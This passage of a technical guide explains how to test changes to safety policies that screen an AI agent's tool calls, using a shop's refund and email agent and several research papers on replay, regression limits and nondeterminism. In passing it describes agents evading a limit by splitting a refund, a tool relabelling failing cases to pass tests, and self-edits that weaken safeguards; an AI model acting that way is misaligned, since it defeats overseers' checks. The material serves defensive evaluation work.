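The four lost cases are regressions, and one of them could be an email that sends the staff's bank details to a stranger. As many as 21 benign cases could also be regressions, even though both policies allow 679, because 21 repairs would offset them. One of these regressions could be the monthly file of addresses for the courier.

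The shop therefore has to compare the two policies case by case and read the regressions. This example has at least 22 among the fixable cases, plus the four risky ones and up to 21 benign ones, and somebody could read them all in an afternoon.

### Limits for each set

An acceptance rule should set a separate limit for each set, so that a gain on risky cases can't pay for a loss on fixable ones. The shop might use these:

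| Cases | Limit for the proposed policy | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that may never fail | All correct | Fails if the bank details are among the four lost cases |
| Risky | Total severity of the misses no higher than now | Depends on which cases it lost |
| Fixable | Share blocked at most 2 percentage points higher than now | Fails, at 38% instead of 12% |
| Benign | False block rate at most 1.5% | Passes, at 1.3% |

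One failed row is enough to stop the change. The shop should write down the limits before running the replay, because a team that has already seen the 38% will be tempted to justify 40%.

Severity weights can't replace the list of cases that must never fail. Suppose the shop grades harm from 0 to 10. The new policy gained ten risky cases, all graded 2. It lost four, of which three are graded 2 and the bank details are graded 9. The gains add up to 20 and the losses to 15, so the weighted score improves although the policy now leaks the bank details. The grades also may not be proportional to damage. A leak graded 9 may do a thousand times as much damage as one graded 2, in which case the shop should give it a much larger weight.

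The list of cases that must always pass should be short, with labels that everyone agrees on, because one wrong label could hold up every future release. The list should also include benign cases, such as an ordinary order lookup.

Some teams will want to weigh misses against false blocks in a single score. Uber's experiment with a list of forbidden requests shows how much then depends on the weights. With the list added, Pal and colleagues counted 27 fewer misses (20 instead of 47) and 46 more false blocks (82 instead of 36). That trade is worthwhile if a miss costs at least 1.7 times as much as a false block:

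46 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.7

Only about 11 of the 27 were attacks, and the rest were requests outside the agent's job. A company that doesn't mind occasional off-topic requests would need to consider an attack at least four times as bad as a false block.

Even that figure is far too low for live traffic, because half of the benchmark's messages should be blocked. If only one live message in a thousand should be blocked, the same change in error rates would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 1,700 times as much harm as a false block. That might be true of a leaked customer database but not of a recipe. With separate limits, the shop doesn't have to agree on a single ratio of harms for every kind of mistake, though it still has to decide how many false blocks it can accept.

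### Uber's three pools

Uber sets limits on three pools of cases, which it divides by where the cases come from:

- The golden pool holds curated cases with unambiguous answers, which every new version must keep getting right.
- The adversarial pool holds attacks and difficult borderline cases.
- The production pool is a sample of live traffic.

A new version of the policy must meet preset limits on the risky, fixable and benign test sets. The limits cover security, usefulness, reliability and speed, but Pal and colleagues don't publish the figures, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

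Uber puts the errors that prompt a change into a separate discovery pool. An automatic tool groups these errors and drafts a revised policy, but it can't change labels, approve its own draft or edit the live policy. Without these restrictions, the easiest way to pass a test would be to relabel the cases that fail. Uber then tests the draft on held-out cases from the three pools, and a person reviews it before it goes through shadow mode and a limited release. The same frozen copy goes through every stage, so nobody can add an untested edit between stages. Uber also limits how many cases can come from any one source, since a single persistent attacker could otherwise fill much of the production pool.

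Uber's published tests include a result that separate limits on false allows and false blocks would have flagged. The team split its benchmark into three parts and tested each version of the policy on a part it hadn't used to write that version. From the second version to the third, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7% and the false allow rate fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, but the false block rate rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each part holds only about 335 benign messages, so the rise amounts to about four messages, and the third part may just have been harder. A company with a 3% limit on false blocks would still have to test the third version on more benign cases before releasing it.

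### Patch tests in an AI search system

*Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives actual limits for a system outside AI safety. Huawei runs an AI search system that finds products and services in a catalogue. Its models follow written guidelines on how to search and which results to choose. A language model reads failed searches and proposes patches, which are small sets of changes to the guidelines. No person approves the individual patches, so the tests have to catch the bad ones.

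Each patch goes through three tests. The system runs the current and patched guidelines in up to three pairs, using the same random seed for both runs in a pair. For the first two tests, a judge model picks the better result or marks the comparison as undecided.

| Queries | What a patch must achieve |
|---|---|
| Target queries: the failures that prompted the patch | On each query, more wins than losses, and at most one unclear result in three |
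| Background queries: searches that already worked | Worse results in at most 2% of comparisons and unclear ones in at most 5% |
| 545 labelled queries | Precision and recall each fall by at most 0.5 percentage points, and F1 by at most 0.3 |

Precision is the share of displayed results that are correct, recall is the share of correct results that the system displays, and F1 combines the two. Each run on the background and labelled queries also has its own limit, which is twice as loose, so that one very bad run is caught even if the other two are good.

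Parts of this design would suit a safety policy. Every target query has to improve, so a large gain on one can't make up for a failure on another. The design also limits unclear results, so a patch can't pass just because the judge couldn't tell. A replay of the shop's policy needs a similar limit on cases marked "unknown".

The system then combines the patches that pass alone. It adds them one at a time, best first, and drops any patch that makes the combination fail the tests. The shop has good reason to copy this step, because edits that pass alone can fail together. For example, one edit might replace card numbers with the tag {CARD}, and another might block emails that contain unfilled template tags. Together they would block every corrected refund confirmation.

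Huawei reports that 83 patches entered these tests between mid-May and mid-June 2026, and 45 passed. It says a batch took about two hours and used 31 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on average. In a live trial, the company also reports, the full system had 38.9% fewer bad results than a system with no guidelines. That comparison doesn't show how much the patch tests contributed.

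The limits compare each batch with the guidelines in use when that batch began, so small permitted losses can add up. Nine batches that each lowered F1 by 0.3 points would all pass, but F1 would fall by 2.7 points in a month. Zhou and colleagues don't report that this happened. The shop's limit on fixable cases has the same flaw, because ten releases could each add two percentage points to the share blocked. The shop also needs a fixed ceiling, such as never blocking more than 15% of fixable cases.

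Allowing a 2% loss on searches that already worked is also too generous for some safety cases. A slightly worse list of birthday cakes does little harm, but the shop can't accept leaking bank details in one run out of fifty.

### Faults that both versions share

A list of changed decisions leaves out every case that both policies get wrong in the same way. In the shop's example, neither policy blocks two of the risky cases. If both policies allow those two cases, they won't appear on the list.

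*Safe Personal RSI* (Pei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for both kinds of fault. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly changes itself. Here, only the written instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant, can change. The test checks first for cases that the new instructions get wrong and the current ones get right, then for cases that the new instructions get wrong whatever the current ones do. The experiments used real models but invented accounts, and the report describes a component developed for the company's own product.

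The researchers proposed two risky edits to see whether the tests would stop a bad update. One told the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf, and the other also told it to share requested mailbox details and stop asking questions. The tests rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt these edits on three models.

With Qwen3-14B, the weakest of the three models, the tests rejected all eight attempts. They were right to, since the edits would have raised the number of violations from 21 in 140 attack runs to 39 and 55. But the instructions that stayed in use still failed in 15% of those runs. The shop should therefore keep a separate list of faults that the old and new instructions share and assign somebody to fix them, because comparing the two versions will not remove them.

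Pei and colleagues' acceptance rule includes a veto. If the search confirms a failure on a case labelled as unauthorised disclosure, the tests reject the attempt even if a later repair removes the fault. The rest of the rule has gaps that the shop can learn from:

- It looks only at the worst of five kinds of violation, which can hide a rise in another kind. Suppose false reports of completed work fall from 8% to 7% of runs while privacy violations rise from 2% to 6%. The worst figure has improved, so the new version can pass, although privacy violations have tripled. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this problem.
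- It divides each kind of violation by all the runs. The set used for these decisions has 16 cases, so a kind of violation with only one case would reach just 6% even if the assistant failed that case every time. The limit is 10%.
- The set contains only one case in which the owner had authorised the disclosure. One repaired version passed the rule and then made no violations in 28 final attack runs, but it failed the authorised case.
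- It usually requires the usefulness score to be at least as high as before. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one edit failed three times on usefulness, although the final evaluation scored it at 0.948 against 0.949 for the original instructions. When scores vary between runs, a limit with no tolerance will reject many harmless changes.

### What runs after a rejection

Stopping a change can be more dangerous than making it, because the current policy stays in place. The shop's first proposal, to block all outside email, would have failed any sensible limit on fixable cases. But if the shop had only rejected it, the agent could have kept emailing the customer list to strangers.

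Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied small programs that must check permission before they act, for example before reading a protected record. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, and each edit had to pass a set of tests. In one experiment, two models each tried to repair the same 42 faulty programs, making two proposals per program. In 14 of the 84 trials, the current program and both proposals all failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original version restored safety.

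The originals were correct by design, but the shop may have no earlier policy it can trust as much. It can still decide in advance what to do if both policies fail. It could return to an older policy that passes today's tests, or switch off the agent's email tool until someone writes a narrower rule. Switching off the tool would delay every refund confirmation, so it makes sense for a leak of the customer list but not for a two-point rise in blocked delivery notices.

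### Adding cases after a failure

When a mistake gets past the policy, the shop should save the call with its context, label it and grade its severity. It should also write matched benign and fixable versions, because a hurried fix is likely to block those too. The saved call and its matched versions should all go in the discovery pool and become a regression test after the release. Held-out tests for that kind of mistake have to come from later traffic or a red team.

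Each new failure added to the test set also biases the comparison against the current policy. If the shop adds 20 leaks that the current policy allowed, that policy gets all 20 wrong, and almost any proposal will look better. The shop can use these cases to check whether the fix works, but it should leave them out when it compares the two policies' overall error rates. Zhou and colleagues similarly keep their target queries separate from the background queries.

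The suite's contents will change from month to month, so a false allow rate of 4% in September and 6% in October may only mean that the October cases were harder. The shop should run the current and proposed policies on the same version of the suite every time, rather than reuse last month's score for the current policy.

### Using the same tests too often

Held-out cases become less reliable as a test when they are reused to choose between versions of a rule. Suppose the shop writes 20 versions, each of which would block 95% of risky cases in the long run. It tests them all on the same 100 held-out risky cases and keeps the best. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the winner will probably block 98 or 99 of the 100, but only about 95% of new cases. The difference is luck, and it can appear even if nobody has read the held-out cases. The effect is smaller for real versions of one rule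 because they share many of their mistakes.

Reading the failures in a test set further weakens it as an independent test, because the next version of the policy will then fit those cases. Pei and colleagues kept 13 kinds of attack out of each round of updates but used the same 13 throughout their exploration. They acknowledge that this reuse limits the attacks' value as an independent test.

The team can slow overfitting to the test set by showing policy writers only whether the policy passed. If someone needs to read a failed case, that case and its near copies should move to the discovery pool, and fresh cases from each month's traffic can replace them. It also helps to reserve one set for final release decisions and record how many times the team has used it.

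### When the rules change

A label is correct only under the rules in force when reviewers wrote it. Suppose the shop stops its agent from issuing refunds of $500 or more. Every refund of that size that reviewers labelled "allow" now needs the label "block". If the shop forgets to change the labels, a policy that follows the new rule will appear to have dozens of regressions, and the replay result will stop a correct change. If the shop changes its courier, the benign case with the old courier's address becomes risky, even though no written rule has changed.

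To find the affected labels, the shop has to record what each one depends on, such as the version of the refund rule or the list of approved addresses. It should then rerun both the current and proposed policies, because the current policy's old score no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when old scores stay in use. In 72 experiments, they let language models edit permission-checking programs for four rounds, then changed how permission worked. One of the two changes let a decision by someone further up the chain cancel a user's permission. Some edited programs had saved money by storing a permission until the user's own record changed. The cancellation didn't change that record, so these programs kept acting without permission.

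For each experiment, the researchers took the latest program that had passed all the old tests and ran it under the new rules. Of the 72 programs, 20 took unauthorised actions, 15 made other mistakes and 37 were still correct. The original program, which checked permission every time, was correct in all 72 experiments. None of the old tests included a permission that somebody had cancelled further up the chain, so relabelling them wouldn't have been enough to find these faults, and the researchers had to add new kinds of test.

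In another 48 experiments, the system kept an archive of earlier programs and chose among them by score. When it used the old scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 experiments, even though the archive contained a correct one each time. When the researchers rescored the archive under the new rules and let the editing continue, the updated tests detected no unsafe programs still in use. Separate tests that the system had never used for scoring still detected unsafe behaviour in three of the 48 experiments.

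In the 72 experiments, rechecking programs under the new rules before they could run took 23% more tests than relying on old results. For the shop, most of the extra work will be relabelling by hand, which is a good reason to record what each label depends on when someone first writes it.

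## What can replay say once the new policy changes the course of events?

The tests so far treat each recorded call as a separate case. But the calls in a session depend on one another, so a policy that changes the decision on one call also changes what comes next.

Suppose the shop's log shows the agent issuing the $1,840 refund, emailing the customer a confirmation and closing the order. The proposed policy blocks refunds of $500 or more, so a replay of the whole trace reports one block followed by two allowed calls. In a live session, though, there would be no refund to confirm. The agent might instead apologise, hand the case to an employee or issue four refunds of $460, and the log contains none of these actions.

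The refund is the trace's first deviation, the first step at which the proposed policy would have acted differently from the recorded one. Up to and including that step, replay shows what the new policy would have done in the session. After it, the log records events that the new policy would not have produced. The later calls are still useful as test cases, because a policy should allow an honest refund confirmation wherever it comes up. But the shop can't use them to predict how a session would go under the new policy. If the trace contained three large refunds, the replay would count three blocks, although the agent might have given up after the first block.

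In *AGENT-RISK* (October 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues worked out how much of a policy change's risk a company can establish from its existing logs.

### A four-step example

In the paper's main example, a second model gives each of the agent's tool calls a risk score before the call runs. The recorded policy allowed every call, while the proposed policy blocks any call that scores above 0.94. One invented session has four steps, numbered from zero.

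| Step | Risk score | Recorded policy | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Allow | Allow |
| 1 | 0.20 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | 0.97 | Allow | Block |
| 3 | 0.30 | Allow | May never happen |

The first deviation is at step 2. The log leaves three questions open:

- What does the block cost? No recorded session ended in a block, so the company has to declare a value. It might count the task as failed and count any harm already done.
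- Does the block prevent harm? If the agent did damage at step 1, the block comes too late. If it did damage at step 3, the block prevents it. A log that says only that the session ended in harm fits both.
- What does the agent do if the policy refuses the call but lets the session go on? The recorded step 3 followed a successful call, so it doesn't show how the agent reacts to a refusal.

### The three-part formula

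A replay can sort every recorded session into one of three groups. In the first, the policies agree at every step. In the second, the new policy ends the session at the first deviation. In the third, the new policy does something else at the first deviation and the session continues. Each session belongs to exactly one group, so the harm rate under the new policy is a sum:

harm rate = (harmful sessions that agree + harmful sessions that stop + harmful sessions that continue) ÷ all sessions

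Until the first deviation, the same agent receives the same inputs under both policies, so any course of events is equally likely under either. If the policies never deviate, this holds for the whole session, and the shop can count the harm directly from the log. For a stopped session, the log covers everything up to the stop, and the declared value covers the rest. For a session that continues, the log does not show what happens after the deviation under the new policy.

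The log does still limit the third part. A session that was already harmful before the deviation stays harmful, and each of the others could go either way. Let A and S be the harmful sessions that agree and stop, C all the sessions that continue, H those of them that were already harmful, and N all sessions. Then:

(A + S + H) ÷ N ≤ harm rate ≤ (A + S + C) ÷ N

The formula depends on four assumptions:

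1. Nothing changes except the policy. The agent's model, the tools, the users and the software that runs the model stay as they were.
2. The agent doesn't learn about the new policy before the policy acts.
3. Each policy always gives the same decision on the same recorded input, and the log contains that input.
4. The declared value correctly describes what follows a stop.

A team can check how consistent its policies are by rerunning them. It needs evidence from outside the log to justify the other assumptions.

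### Stricter, looser and modifying policies

A policy that is stricter than the recorded one and ends the session whenever it blocks something will either match the recorded decisions or stop the session. Replay can therefore determine its harm rate, however long the sessions are. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 600 sessions of up to 40 steps. From step 15 onwards, the estimated harm rate for a stopping policy stayed between 4.3% and 6.7%, a range that allows for some unknown outcomes. They also considered a policy that refuses the risky call and lets the agent try again. Its decisions matched the recorded ones in 77% of sessions after one step and 57% after 40. By then, its harm rate could be anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%, based on the log.

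Many real policies, including Claude Code's auto mode, let the agent try again after a block. A block in the shop's replay therefore belongs in the third group unless it ends the session. The shop could end the session and pass the customer to an employee. That would make the policy easier to assess, but the shop would then have to estimate what the employee would do.

A looser policy has the same problem as one that allows retries, because the log doesn't record what would have happened if a call the old policy blocked had gone through. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to record traffic under the most permissive policy that is still safe and to replay stricter policies on that log.

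Their experiments don't include policies that modify calls, but the same reasoning suggests how to treat them. A modified call still runs, so the session continues, and its later steps may differ if the change affects anything the agent reads. If the policy masks a card number in an outgoing email, the mail tool reports "sent" either way, so the rest of the recording probably still shows what would happen, at least until the customer replies. If the policy narrows a search, the agent sees different orders and may act differently at every later step. If it lowers a refund, the tool may report a different amount, which the agent then has to explain to the customer. If the policy modifies only the last step, there are no later steps to predict. For other sessions, the shop could keep the rest of the recording where the tool's response stays the same and treat the outcome as unknown where it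 changes.

### Why random choices help

This kind of replay comes from recommender systems. Zhao and colleagues trace it to a 2011 paper by Lihong Li and colleagues on recommending news articles, and also cite a 2013 paper by Léon Bottou and colleagues on online advertising. Both papers belong to off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Their methods rely on logs in which the old system made some choices at random.

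Suppose a news site tosses a coin to decide which of two articles each visitor sees, and records whether they click. To test a new recommender, the site keeps only the visits where the recommender would have picked the article the visitor saw. About half the visits qualify, and they are a fair sample because the coin toss didn't depend on who was visiting. If the site had always shown younger visitors the sports article, the log would contain no evidence of how they respond to the other article, however many visits it covered.

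The odds don't have to be even, as long as the site knows them:

estimated click rate = sum of (1 ÷ probability of the recorded choice) over matching visits with a click ÷ all visits

If the site showed an article to one visitor in ten, each matching click on it counts as ten.

Safety policies rarely make random choices, so their logs seldom allow such comparisons. Sessions also have many steps. If a policy chose randomly between two actions at each of ten steps, only about one session in 1,000 would match a new policy's choices at every step. A stopping policy avoids this problem because the agent takes no steps after the stop.

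The shop could refuse a small random share of harmless calls to see how its agent reacts, but the agent may react differently to a refused order lookup than to a refused large refund. To predict the agent's behavior under the new policy from the log alone, the shop would need recorded reactions to everything the agent would read under that policy. Most agents read the whole conversation, so even a differently worded refusal is a new input. Zhao and colleagues set out the conditions for this approach but didn't test it.

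### A proof of what logs must keep

Replay testing requires the right records even for a policy that ends the session. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log determines the first two parts of the formula if and only if sessions with identical records always contribute the same amount to the formula. When this condition holds, the team can read each session's contribution from its record.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two sessions can leave identical records even if the harm came before the stop in one and after it in the other. Suppose also that the harm always comes before the stop at one company and after it at another. The new policy would prevent none of the harm at the first company and all of it at the second, but their logs are identical. Any calculation on the logs therefore gives the same answer for both companies and must be wrong for at least one. Collecting more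 sessions doesn't help, because the logs would still be identical.

The proof assumes that any mix of sessions is possible. A company that knows more, such as that its agent can only do damage in its last step, may need less logged data.

Whether a policy passes can depend on whether the log records which step caused the harm. In a test on 300 recorded sessions, researchers who had that record could claim with 95% confidence that a stopping policy's harm rate was at most 6.4%. When they removed the record, the lowest upper bound they could support rose to 15.9%. They had counted 12 sessions as harmful but now had to count 37, because the harm in the other 25 might have come before the stop. A company with a 10% limit could approve the policy from the first log but not from the second.

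Sometimes a team can work out later when the harm happened. In a simulated airline booking system, Zhao and colleagues ran a fixed checker over the recorded calls and found when the harm happened in all 1,200 sessions. The shop could do the same for leaked card numbers if it kept the full text of its emails. It would have more trouble with a complaint that arrives a week later and doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

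### Rerunning only the open sessions

When a policy lets the agent try again, the team needs to rerun only the sessions whose outcomes can't be determined from the log, starting each from a state saved at the first refusal.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in a sandbox where an agent does programming tasks by typing commands. A session counts as harmful if the agent uses the network, changes files outside two permitted folders, runs a destructive command outside them or gives itself extra privileges. The researchers recorded 7,200 sessions in which every command ran, and saved the state of the sandbox before each command with a high risk score. They then assessed two policies that refuse risky commands and let the agent retry up to twice. The lenient policy intervenes in 14% of sessions and the strict one in 41%.

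For the strict policy, the count was:

| Sessions | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Policies agree throughout | 4,271 | 387 |
| First refusal at the last step, so nothing follows | 92 | 23 |
| First refusal earlier, rerun from the saved state | 2,837 | 730 |
| Total | 7,200 | 1,140 |

1,140 ÷ 7,200 ≈ 15.8%

Without the reruns, the upper bound is 45.1%, because all 2,837 open sessions might have been harmful. The lower bound is 10.0%, because about 310 of them were already harmful before the refusal.

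The researchers froze their estimates before looking at the live-run results. The table also includes three shortcuts that give a single figure without reruns.

| Source of the harm rate | Lenient policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Shortcut: treat every refusal as the end of the session | 24.4% | 10.0% |
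| Shortcut: ignore the new policy | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Shortcut: delete refused commands and keep the rest | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The bounds are wider for the strict policy because it interrupts more sessions. A policy-only replay would show more changed decisions for it, but the log would provide less evidence of what those changes lead to.

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a policy only if they could be 95% confident that its harm rate was at most 25% and its task success rate at least 37%. They couldn't decide on either policy from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected the lenient policy and approved the strict one, and the live runs led to the same decisions.

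A team that treated every refusal as the end of the session and took the resulting figures at face value would have got both decisions wrong. This method leaves out any harm the agent does after a refusal, which puts the lenient policy's harm rate just under the limit. It also leaves out the tasks the agent goes on to finish, which puts the strict policy's success rate at only 33.4%. Deleting the refused commands led to the right decisions here but overstated the harm rate by more than two percentage points in both cases.

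The reruns slightly underestimated live harm. In this experiment and two smaller ones, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the estimate, so a company near its limit should allow for that gap. The cause is unclear, and the researchers checked only the files in the restored sandboxes. An error in restoring the state would affect only sessions that continue. If 41% of sessions continue and the error changes their harm rate by five percentage points, the overall estimate would be off by about two points. All the agents came from one family of models and none was trying to evade the policy, so the estimates may be less accurate for other agents.

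The starting state also affects the result. In another experiment, a second agent took over a half-finished task in the first agent's workspace and broke a rule in 11.5% of runs. The rate was about 11.8% when the researchers started the second agent from a saved copy of such a workspace, but 17.8% when they gave it a clean workspace.

### What the reruns cost

The reruns for both policies took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, 15% as many as it took to run both policies live on every task. But Zhao and colleagues later calculated that a smaller live test, with about twice as many calls as the reruns, would have had a 90% chance of reaching both decisions.

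This comparison excludes the 102,779 calls used to record the log. With those included, the smaller live test would have used less than half as many calls as the reruns. Reruns therefore save calls when the log comes from normal operation, as the shop's does, but not when a team has to generate a log for the purpose. A live test also exposes customers to a policy that may be bad.

The experiment's 16,456 saved states took 441 gigabytes in total and about three seconds each. A team can save far fewer states if every proposed policy blocks calls above some risk score, because such a policy's first block always falls on a call that scores higher than every earlier one. In the four-step example, no threshold could make step 3 the first block, since step 2 scored higher. Saving only the states needed to measure harm would have cut the total to 6,332 states and 173 gigabytes.

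A team can also rerun a random sample of the open sessions. Under the strict policy, 410 sessions were known to be harmful before any reruns, and the 25% limit allows 1,800. The policy would have exceeded the limit only if more than 1,390 of the 2,837 open sessions, or 49%, had been harmful. The actual share was 26%, so a sample of 100 would probably have been enough to show that the policy met the harm limit. Checking the success rate would have taken many more reruns, because its lower confidence bound of 38.9% was much closer to the required 37%.

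### When the assumptions fail

Replacing the agent's model breaks the first assumption. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 sessions, and it reproduced none of the sessions, while the old model reproduced all 99. The old log therefore couldn't show whether the new model was more harmful. If the shop upgrades its agent's model, it can still use its old traces as test cases, but it needs new sessions to estimate how often a policy will intervene.

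Telling the agent about the policy breaks the second assumption. The researchers ran 400 tasks under a stopping policy, once with a notice about it in the agent's prompt and once without. The policy stopped 181 sessions with the notice and 153 without it, while 10 sessions were harmful in both cases. The experiment can't show whether the agent reacted to the meaning of the notice or would have reacted the same way to any added text. Either way, if the shop adds "you may not issue refunds of $500 or more" to the agent's instructions when it introduces the refund limit, the agent's behavior may differ from the old log from the first step.

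The declared value of a stop can also be wrong. In a log of 1,000 sessions, a stopping policy would have ended 372 before any harm occurred. Counting all of those as harmless gives a harm rate of 3.9%. But a stopped task can still cause harm later, for example if the user runs the dangerous command by hand. If that happens with probability p, the rate becomes:

3.9% + 37.2% × p

It reaches 10% when p is about 16%. The live runs gave 3.0%, but they also ended at the stop, so they don't test this assumption. The shop could test it by checking how many customers whose refunds were stopped then phoned and got the wrong amount from an employee.

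### Offline accuracy and completed tasks

Two other 2026 papers tested guards both on recorded actions and in live tasks. In each live test, the agent tries again after the guard refuses an action.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyGuard, a small model trained to check a web agent's actions against written rules, such as a ban on deleting anything without confirmation. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the agent can delete only those entries or also delete unrelated browsing history. The best guard tested was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general-purpose model.

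| Guard | Accuracy on recorded cases | Tasks completed within the rules, no guard | Tasks completed within the rules, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 90.1% | 10.2% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview on OSGuard | 79.9% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

PolicyGuard blocked 72% of the forbidden actions that the agent proposed in the live test, but the agent completed only about one task in six within the rules. Blocking a wrong action doesn't show the agent what to do instead. The guard also had to judge each action before the session was over in the live test, whereas in the main offline test it read whole sessions. Its accuracy was 81.9% in a separate offline test that showed it only the first five actions. Wen and colleagues don't give the number of live tasks, but the completion rates would fit five and eight out of 49, which would be a gain of three tasks.

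With the guard, the agent completed 15 of OSGuard's 45 live tasks unsafely, down from 17 without it. The guard turned one unsafe result into a safe one and halted another unsafe run after its retries. It also halted a task that the agent had completed safely without the guard, so safe completions stayed at 28. Differences this small could also come from ordinary variation between runs.

The weak live result comes partly from the guard misjudging actions, and not only from what happens after a refusal. The 79.9% is an average over 324 recorded actions, many of them easier to judge. On the 58 actions that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took from runs of the live tasks, the guard was right only half the time. A team that had checked those 58 separately would have expected little from the guard. But it would have needed to run the agent to learn that one refusal led to a safe result and that others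 left the task unfinished.

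## How do you test when the same replay gives different answers?

Two replays of the same log give the same decisions if the shop's policy consists of written rules, but will usually differ on a few cases if the policy is a prompt for a language model. A comparison of the current and proposed prompts will therefore include some changed decisions that the proposal didn't cause.

The shop should therefore start by replaying its current policy against itself. Suppose each run departs from a case's usual answer 2% of the time. Two runs disagree on a case when exactly one of them departs:

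2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9%

On 500 cases, that is about 20 changed decisions with no change to the policy. If the proposed policy differs from the current one on 23 cases, noise could explain nearly all of them. If it differs on 60, noise can't explain most of them. The noise also varies from one pair of replays to the next (12 to 28 changed decisions would be normal here), so the shop should repeat the self-comparison a few times.

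Alternating between the two policies works better than running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a provider's model update can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's own code. If an update arrives on Monday night, the shop will wrongly attribute the difference to its new policy.

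### Where the variation comes from

The total amount of noise doesn't tell the shop what to fix. Each source needs its own test.

| Source | How to measure it separately |
|---|---|
| The policy's random sampling | Replay the policy on the same recorded inputs, at its normal settings and with sampling switched off |
| Server load | With sampling switched off, replay at quiet and busy times |
| The agent's responses | Run the agent several times from one saved state under the same policy |
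| Tool state | Send the same tool calls twice, without the agent |
| The grader | Grade the same saved outputs twice |

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Larsen (2025) tested how this randomness affects refusals, which resemble a policy's blocks, in *The Instability of Safety*. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each temperature, and had another model label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs.

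| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The unstable requests were mostly of one kind. In an exploratory breakdown by keyword, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that decisions vary when it's unclear what counts as harm. In the shop, they would then vary more for large refunds than for stolen customer lists.

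Temperature 0 ought to remove the randomness, but the first column of the table isn't zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the model's probabilities for "block" and "allow". When the two are almost equally likely, the shop's replay can give a different answer depending on how many requests other customers are sending.

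Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. A policy that writes out its reasoning before answering has hundreds of points at which it can diverge, compared with one for a policy that answers with a single word. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% between setups that should have been equivalent.

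When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A team that runs its own model can make this change, but a team that rents one usually can't. Zhao and colleagues advise recording which serving mode was in use, since a rerun on a server with batch-dependent results may not reproduce the log. Repeatable answers can still be unreliable. If a policy is almost equally likely to approve or refuse a refund, it will give the same answer each time with the modified software, but a slightly different wording of the request could reverse that answer.

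In policy-only replay, the agent's responses don't vary because they come from the log. When the agent runs live, longer tasks tend to vary more. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an agent that tests car infotainment systems, ran six scenarios five times each, and three gave the same outcome every time. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps were stable, and those with more than seven were less so. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. The runs that reached a verdict agreed with each other. The shop should count unfinished runs separately so that it doesn't mistake them for changed decisions.

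Tool state can change between runs too. In Huawei's search system, an item might sell out after the run with the old guidelines and before the run with the new ones. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by replaying both against the same frozen copy of the catalogue. (A frozen copy can itself be unrealistic, and no number of repeated runs will reveal that.)

Finally, the same answer can get different labels from different graders, or from the same grader on different runs. Larsen had two judge models label the same answers from two of his models, and the judges agreed on 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.62. For Llama, 32% of requests changed label at least once in 20 runs under one judge and 27.3% under the other. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. This is less of a problem for a simple replay of blocks and allows, because the policy returns its decision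 directly, but a replay that judges modifications or an agent's final answer depends on the grader.

You can check the grader by running it on cases with known answers. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) uses such cases to estimate how consistently an agent will carry out a software test, and recommends against using agents that score poorly to run the test.

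### Three runs and a majority vote

The obvious remedy is to run each policy three times on every case and take the majority decision. If a run departs from the usual answer with probability p, the majority departs with probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

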